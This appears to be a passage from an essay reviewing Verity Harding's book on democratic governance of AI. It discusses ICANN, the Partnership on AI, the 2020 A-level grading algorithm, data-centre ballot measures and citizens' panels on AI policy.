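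In a footnote to *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman grants that ICANN may be a model of transparent deliberation, but objects that it deals with an "exceptionally narrow and easily defined category of disputes". Two companies cannot both run .amazon, so somebody has to decide between them, and everyone loses if the network splits into rival lists of domain names. That gives even bitter opponents a reason to compromise. Governments face no equivalent pressure to agree on whether a chatbot may counsel a suicidal teenager. Countries can give different answers, and a company that dislikes one country's answer can often do business in another.

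Sophia Bekele, who fought ICANN over the .africa domain, points out in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that ICANN's mandate never covered content, data or digital markets. She thinks it was wise not to extend it. Harding's best example of open rule-making therefore had no say over the internet questions that trouble most people, such as what social networks showed them or how advertisers tracked them.

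ICANN is also slow. It took applications for new domain endings in 2012 and scheduled the next round for 2026. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, finds that ICANN's model makes it hard to coordinate action against online scams at the speed and scale needed.

The model would suit some parts of AI better than others. Companies already have a reason to agree on a common format for labelling generated images, or on how an AI agent should identify itself to a website, because neither is much use if other companies' software cannot read it. An open body of engineers, companies and users could set such standards well. It would be much less useful for deciding whether police should scan crowds, because the people who want a limit can offer nothing the police need in return.

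Harding says this kind of rule-making depends on compromise, humility and "acceptance that your world view might not be correct". Drawing on her years in the industry, she admits that technology companies have little of these.

### The Partnership on AI

Harding helped to try a similar approach in AI years before she wrote the book. She co-founded the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft launched in September 2016. Apple soon joined. The founders divided the board equally between companies and outsiders, and the membership grew to include universities, charities and news organisations. The partnership could publish research and recommend good practice, but could not make members follow its advice.

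The online human rights campaign group Access Now joined the Partnership on AI with high hopes. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", and warned that ethical principles were only a first step towards binding safeguards. It left in October 2020, after about a year. In its resignation letter, it said civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the partnership. It had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitude or got them to consult civil society systematically.

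Access Now was also campaigning for an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, a position it accepted the partnership would never adopt. A body that includes both the sellers of a technology and people who want to ban it will struggle to take a firm position on it. The partnership did take firm positions on some issues, such as opposing the use of algorithms to assess whether defendants should stay in jail before trial. But VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* reported that the partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether companies had softened them. ICANN is more open, since its minutes record how each director voted.

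Terah Lyons, then the partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that it worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour. The departure of one member, Access Now, does not prove her wrong, and its views were unusually far from those of the companies. Still, its complaint fits the partnership's design, which let companies ignore advice without losing products or customers, while a charity that lost an argument could do little except leave.

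The partnership later asked companies for more evidence of what they did. In 2023 it published guidance on AI-generated media, with OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC among the first supporters, and asked signatories to report publicly on how they had applied it. In 2025 it published advice, still voluntary for companies, on detecting AI agents' failures as they happen.

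## Protests, elections and citizens' panels

Most people will never sit on a committee like Warnock's or travel to an ICANN meeting. Harding advises them to write to their representatives, work through their unions and speak up at work. One letter rarely changes anything, but workers can refuse to do work their employer needs.

Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023, partly to restrict AI-generated scripts, and the actors joined them two months later, as Halpern recalled in The New York Review of Books. The contract that ended the writers' strike that September stopped studios from requiring writers to use AI. The writers didn't need technical expertise to win this, because the studios could not make their programmes without them. Workers have this kind of power only as long as their employer needs them, and AI puts that need in doubt.

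Protests by employees can also succeed, though the results don't always last. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025.

### The exam grades of 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Universities choose students largely by their A-levels, the exams that many pupils take at eighteen, so the class of 2020 still needed grades. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. Teachers' estimates tend to be generous, and ministers wanted results in line with earlier years, so Ofqual used an algorithm to lower the estimates.

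As UnHerd (2020) explained, the algorithm took the range of grades that a school's pupils had achieved in a subject over the previous three years and applied it to the new class, with some adjustment if the class had done better or worse in earlier exams. The teacher's ranking then determined which pupil got which grade. If one in ten of a school's chemistry pupils had earned an A, the top two in a class of twenty would get an A and the third would get a B, however good the third was. For classes of five or fewer, Ofqual used the teachers' estimates because there were too few past results.

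*A-level results* (Elbanna and Engesmo, 2020) reports that nearly 40 per cent of the grades released on 13 August in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were lower than teachers' assessments. Strong pupils at schools with weak records risked losing the most. In England, the share of the poorest pupils with a C or better was 10.4 percentage points below their teachers' estimates, compared with 8.3 points for the richest. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 points at private schools, where small classes are common, and by 2 points at comprehensives.

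Those last figures look worse than they are because private schools already had more than twice the share of top grades. In proportion, both rises were about a tenth. UnHerd also noted that Ofqual had checked that groups such as boys or poorer pupils would do about as well as in recent years. The algorithm mostly preserved an existing inequality, but some pupils still lost university places because of how other people had done in 2018.

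The Institute for the Future of Work recounts that pupils marched in London, some chanting "Fuck the algorithm", and that two campaign groups, Foxglove and the Good Law Project, brought legal challenges. The government gave in on Monday 17 August, four days after the results, and accepted the teachers' grades. Axios (2020) reported "days of front-page controversies". According to Aibrary's audio summary of *AI Needs You*, Harding uses the protests to show that participation works, though Halpern's long review does not mention them.

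The protests worked, and faster than anything else Harding describes. According to an LSE blog post (2020), pupils, parents, teachers and journalists became "a critical audience" that examined the algorithm, its data and the poor arrangements for appeals. Ofqual had already asked for views on its plans in April and received more than 12,000 responses, but people who did not yet know their grades could hardly tell how the plans would affect them. The Royal Statistical Society offered two independent experts, but they declined to sign Ofqual's confidentiality agreement.

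The pupils also had advantages that most people harmed by an algorithm's decision lack. Hundreds of thousands of them got their results on the same morning, and they could compare their grades with the ones their teachers had given. The government could correct the results with one announcement because the teachers' grades were already in a database. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm usually finds out alone and has nothing to compare the decision with.

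The protesters also did not settle how to grade pupils fairly without exams. Jones and Safak (2020), writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, thought that an algorithm could in principle have standardised grades effectively, and that there were "no good options". After the reversal, the share of A and A* grades in England rose to about 38 per cent, from 25 per cent the year before. In 2021 the government left grading to teachers. HEPI's *The school grading drama unfolds in five acts* calls this lurching to "the opposite extreme". The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the algorithm had done roughly what ministers wanted. Raconteur reports that a study of AI marking also went on hold, even though Ofqual's algorithm used ordinary statistics rather than AI.

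### Data centres on the ballot

American voters have found that they can vote against one part of the AI industry, its data centres. These are buildings full of computers, and the largest ones for AI can use as much electricity as a city. Neighbours object to the noise and the water use, and people much further away worry about their electricity bills. In a newsletter post, "The AI Election", Harding wrote about the candidates who campaigned against data centres.

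In November 2025 John McAuliff won a seat in Virginia's legislature after campaigning almost entirely about data centres, as Heatmap's *This Virginia Election Was a Warning for Data Centers* reported. Democrats also won two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity prices. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, thought the politics of AI infrastructure could be a "sleeper issue" in 2026.

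Politicians began to change their positions well before the next vote. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called his state "the epicenter of AI development". By August 2026 he was pushing to restrict data centres in rural areas and end their tax incentives, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). New York's Democratic governor ordered a one-year ban on large data centres, PBS reported. In Ohio, supporters of the Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers". In a campaign memo described by MPR News (2026), Republicans warned the technology industry that a defeat for Husted would make politicians across the country wary of data centres.

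Husted lost on 3 November. The same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one went against the industry, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville and Urbana banned data centres, while Sunbury banned any that use more than 25 megawatts. Democrats won a third seat on Georgia's five-member commission, which gave them a majority, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. The new governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised to pause construction, according to Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*.

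The local measures went further than anything Harding asks for because most of them let voters make the decision themselves, though some of the questions in Illinois were only advisory. The other results are harder to interpret. Ruddock points out that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and people were also angry about grocery prices and corruption. In Wisconsin, Francesca Hong opposed data centres but lost the Democratic primary for governor by less than a percentage point. The Intercept (2026) called her defeat a loss for the movement.

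Winning a vote does not always stop a data centre either. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 to reject Project Blue, a data centre linked to Amazon. According to State of AI, the project went ahead anyway through the county and a state utility approval. Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for another large site, then settled when the developer sued. OpenAI and Oracle broke ground there in 2026. Keith (2026) reported in *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* that Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate, held a rally in front of the site two months later. He won his election after construction had begun.

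There is also a limit to what people can say about AI by voting on a building. Harding wants citizens to judge uses of AI, such as whether it should act as a doctor or whether a concert hall should scan faces. A town that bans a data centre may only move it to the next county, where its software will do the same things. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the local fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life, but a ban on buildings is an imprecise way to express that anxiety. Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, also finds that some of the local concerns are overstated.

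### Public opinion and company money

In her 2024 review, Halpern wrote that "public concern is no match for corporate dollars." She cited Ipsos polls in which more than 70 per cent of Americans wanted standards to test the safety of AI, and 83 per cent did not trust the companies to develop it responsibly. Congress had passed no such standards.

The companies have since spent much more. Brookings reported in July 2026 that technology leaders were putting tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, took money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Ruddock finds that it and similar groups gained little from their spending in the November elections. Halpern's review notes that technology companies also spent more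 than €100 million in a single year trying to persuade the European Union to make its AI rules voluntary, but the EU passed binding ones.

So the side with more money can lose, but data centres are unusually easy to oppose. Residents know where the building will go, they can see their electricity bills, and a local council or a ballot can often stop it. A rule about how a laboratory must test its models doesn't affect any particular neighbourhood, and hardly anyone notices if a lobbyist gets a clause removed. The Ipsos polls show that most Americans want safety standards, but not that they would change their vote to get them.

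Politicians also want what the industry brings, even when it gives them no money. Ruddock cites a campaign group's estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost close to $3.3 billion. Abbott stopped courting the industry after his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, made data centres an issue, but he still lost to her.

Ruth Aylett makes a related complaint from the left in *How history suggests AI might be regulated*, her review of Harding's book for the Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper. She argues that the "we" who will control AI in the book is "very much official society", and that the book doesn't mention the labour movement. The newspaper's introduction to the review calls this "political blindness". Aylett still thinks Harding is right to tell people to get involved, and points to a draft bill on AI at work from the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British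 unions.

Halpern's criticism is fair. Harding does advise individuals to work through their unions, but she doesn't explain how they could overcome an opponent with far more money. Her nearest answer is political leadership, but the leaders in her histories rarely had to overrule companies as rich as today's. Governments owned the rockets in 1967, IVF was a tiny business in 1984, and in her account of the internet, Washington let the companies take over. The votes of November 2026 are a better reply to Halpern than anything in the book.

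### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' panel gives a small number of people time to work out their own answer, while a ballot measure offers voters a yes or a no, often after a short and expensive campaign. Harding does not appear to have endorsed such panels, but others propose them for the same purpose. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* argues for them much as she might, with experts telling us "what's possible" and the public telling us "what's desirable".

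Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held a citizens' panel in the spring of 2026 on how the county government should use AI, if at all. The county planned to post invitations to residents and draw about 40 members by lot from those who replied, matching the county by gender, race, location and other characteristics, as The Daily Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* explained beforehand. For example, if a quarter of residents are over sixty, about a quarter of the members should be too. This matching corrects much of the bias in who comes forward, which nobody corrected in the letters to the Warnock Committee. It can't correct all of it, because people who would never answer such an invitation have no chance of a seat.

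The 29 residents who took part worked for around 40 hours over three weekends, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The plan was for them to hear from academics, officials and campaigners, deliberate, and then draft recommendations. They produced 35, on subjects including privacy, environmental impact and human oversight. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reported in July that council members said they would take the recommendations seriously and consider making them law. The panel's formal role was only advisory, because the council had not promised to adopt any of the recommendations.

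AI companies have run their own exercises, which have achieved less. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore describes how Anthropic and a partner organisation collected principles from about 1,000 Americans in 2023 and trained a model on them. In some areas the model was less biased than one trained on the company's own principles. But a small internal team wrote the new principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, with help from a few outside experts and Claude itself. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of gathering public views. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

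In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) argues that the public should define the values and priorities and leave experts to carry them out. He helped build a similar programme at Meta. But a company that runs such an exercise can keep the results it likes and ignore the rest, much as members of the Partnership on AI could.

Landemore nevertheless wants to start with the companies, because their chatbots already reach hundreds of millions of people and no government can consult so many so quickly. The chatbots would ask users what AI should and should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft. People would then debate the draft online, and national and global citizens' assemblies could change or replace it. She admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, since chatbot users do not represent humanity and the models have values of their own. Her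 plan would also let the companies ask the public how far they should be restrained and summarise the answers.

She expects the final document to have moral rather than legal force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A panel can have more effect if a government follows it up, for example with a referendum. Ireland asked 99 citizens to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, and most recommended changing it. The government then put the question to a referendum in May 2018, and 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban. France gave 150 citizens a similar task on climate policy in 2019. President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but no referendum followed, and his government weakened or dropped many of the proposals.
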